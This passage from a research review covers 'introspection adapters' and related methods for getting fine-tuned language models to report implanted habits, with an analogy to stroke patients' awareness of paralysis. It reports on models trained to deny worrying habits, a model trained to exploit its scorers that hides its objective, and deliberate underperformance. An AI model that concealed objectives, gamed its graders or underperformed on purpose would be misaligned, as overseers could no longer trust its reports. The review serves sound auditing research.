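Shenoy, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Introspection Adapters*, tried to make models describe habits they had picked up in fine-tuning. They made hundreds of copies of Llama 3.3 70B and gave each a known habit, such as mentioning tidal pools in any context or adding errors when asked to fix spelling. They then trained a single LoRA, the introspection adapter, to make each copy describe its own habit when the adapter was attached. The questions were general and didn't mention the habit, so the adapter had to rely on differences between the copies.

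The researchers added a second stage of training to try to reduce invented habits. They applied the adapter to copies it had not been trained on, had a judge score the descriptions for accuracy, and trained the adapter to favour the more accurate ones. They also trained it to favour a copy's true description over descriptions of unrelated habits.

The researchers tested the adapter on AuditBench, a set of 56 models with worrying habits that their developers had trained them to deny. An AI investigator with the adapter identified the habit within ten guesses in 59% of runs, compared with 53% for the next best tool. The adapter described the habit correctly at least once for 50 of the 56 models. Another model had been trained to exploit flaws in the systems that score its answers. With the adapter, the model reported 16 of 52 habits, compared with two without it, but it never mentioned the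 objective that connected them.

The adapter's main weakness is false positives. When the researchers attached it to the original Llama model, it often reported behaviours from its training examples that the model didn't have. It mentioned deliberate underperformance in 33.0% of its replies on two models that did underperform deliberately, but also in 15.8% of its replies on models that didn't. If one model in ten underperformed deliberately, only about 19% of the replies that mentioned it would be correct.

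The result may be partly due to Llama itself. In *Did you lie?*, Cooney, Africa and Irving (2026) asked the ordinary version of Llama about four traits that researchers often implant, such as inventing citations. It reported having them on 17.5% to 20% of the questions, although it had not been trained to show any of them. Two newer Qwen models did so on at most 2.5%. Llama also answered yes when asked whether it had a hidden objective, but no when asked whether it had a secret one.

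The adapter's reports also depend on which habits its training set includes. When Shenoy and colleagues added model copies with harmless habits to the set, the share of correct reports about one group of harmful models fell from 40.5% to 25.6%.

Shenoy and colleagues still argue that the adapter draws out knowledge the models already have. In a smaller Qwen model, adding one fixed pattern to the activations of a single layer made correct descriptions more than twice as common. A fixed pattern can't contain a different description for each copy of the model, so the details must have come from the copies. This is some of the best evidence in the report so far for a blocked signal, although Shenoy and colleagues don't claim that it amounts to introspection in Binder's sense.

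The pattern could also work by making a model more inclined to confess. In a preliminary analysis, *Who does the confessing and will they confess to anything* matched the adapter's detection rate by steering the model towards a persona. The adapter also misreported almost every time when the researchers started its answer with misleading or even neutral words. This inclination and real information about the habit may both contribute, so researchers also need to ask about habits that a model lacks.

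In a follow-up, *Revealing Hidden Model Behaviors with Task-Specific Self-Reports*, Kutsyk and Zieliński (2026) tested the introspection adapter on seven implanted behaviours. It missed some entirely and consistently reported wrong ones instead. They trained a separate adapter for each model on the data that had produced its behaviour. These adapters detected all seven behaviours and made roughly half as many false reports.

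One advantage of an adapter is that developers can remove it for ordinary work. *Split Personality Training* (2026) uses the same approach, storing an honest persona in a LoRA that stays off while the model writes its main answer. Confession training changes the weights that the model uses for everything, so in theory it could reduce ability. But keeping self-assessment separate may make it less accurate. When Yang and colleagues compared methods on two small models, separate adapters and classifiers scored 0.62 to 0.73 on maths, while reinforcement learning on the whole model scored 0.84 to 0.85.

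### Compared with showing patients their own behaviour

The patients who regained awareness after watching themselves on video were shown evidence of their paralysis rather than trained to admit it. The closest equivalent for a model is to include a record of its failures in the conversation. In the experiment with contracts, this feedback made some models more cautious, but their forecasts were still too high.

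Feng and colleagues also found that a model admitted failure more often when they inserted the paragraph break that usually came before an admission. Adding a message that a checker had found the answer wrong did not make the admissions more consistent, but supplying the first few words of an admission had a larger effect. The model seems to have had trouble starting the admission rather than lacking evidence that it had failed. A patient who responds to a video presumably lacked evidence, since the video supplies that but no words.

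Training on thousands of rewarded examples is more like drilling a patient to say "my left arm is paralysed". The patient might learn the sentence and still grasp a tray by one handle. Confession training and Li's fine-tuning change what a model says about its conduct but aren't designed to change the conduct itself. Capability self-assessment comes closer to restoring useful awareness, because the model learns to choose which problems to attempt.

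The parallel also fails because a patient's arm stays paralysed whatever the patient learns to say about it. Correcting a model's self-report can change the ability that the report describes, as fine-tuning models on their own records did, so researchers have to test the model again to tell whether the new report is true.

Introspection adapters have no clinical counterpart. Shenoy and colleagues could train an adapter on hundreds of copies of one model, each with a habit they had chosen, whereas a clinician has one patient with one unplanned injury. The adapter is also an added part that learned from other copies, so its success doesn't show that a model could describe its habits unaided. The patients in the video studies had no such addition and had to recognise their paralysis with a brain damaged by stroke.
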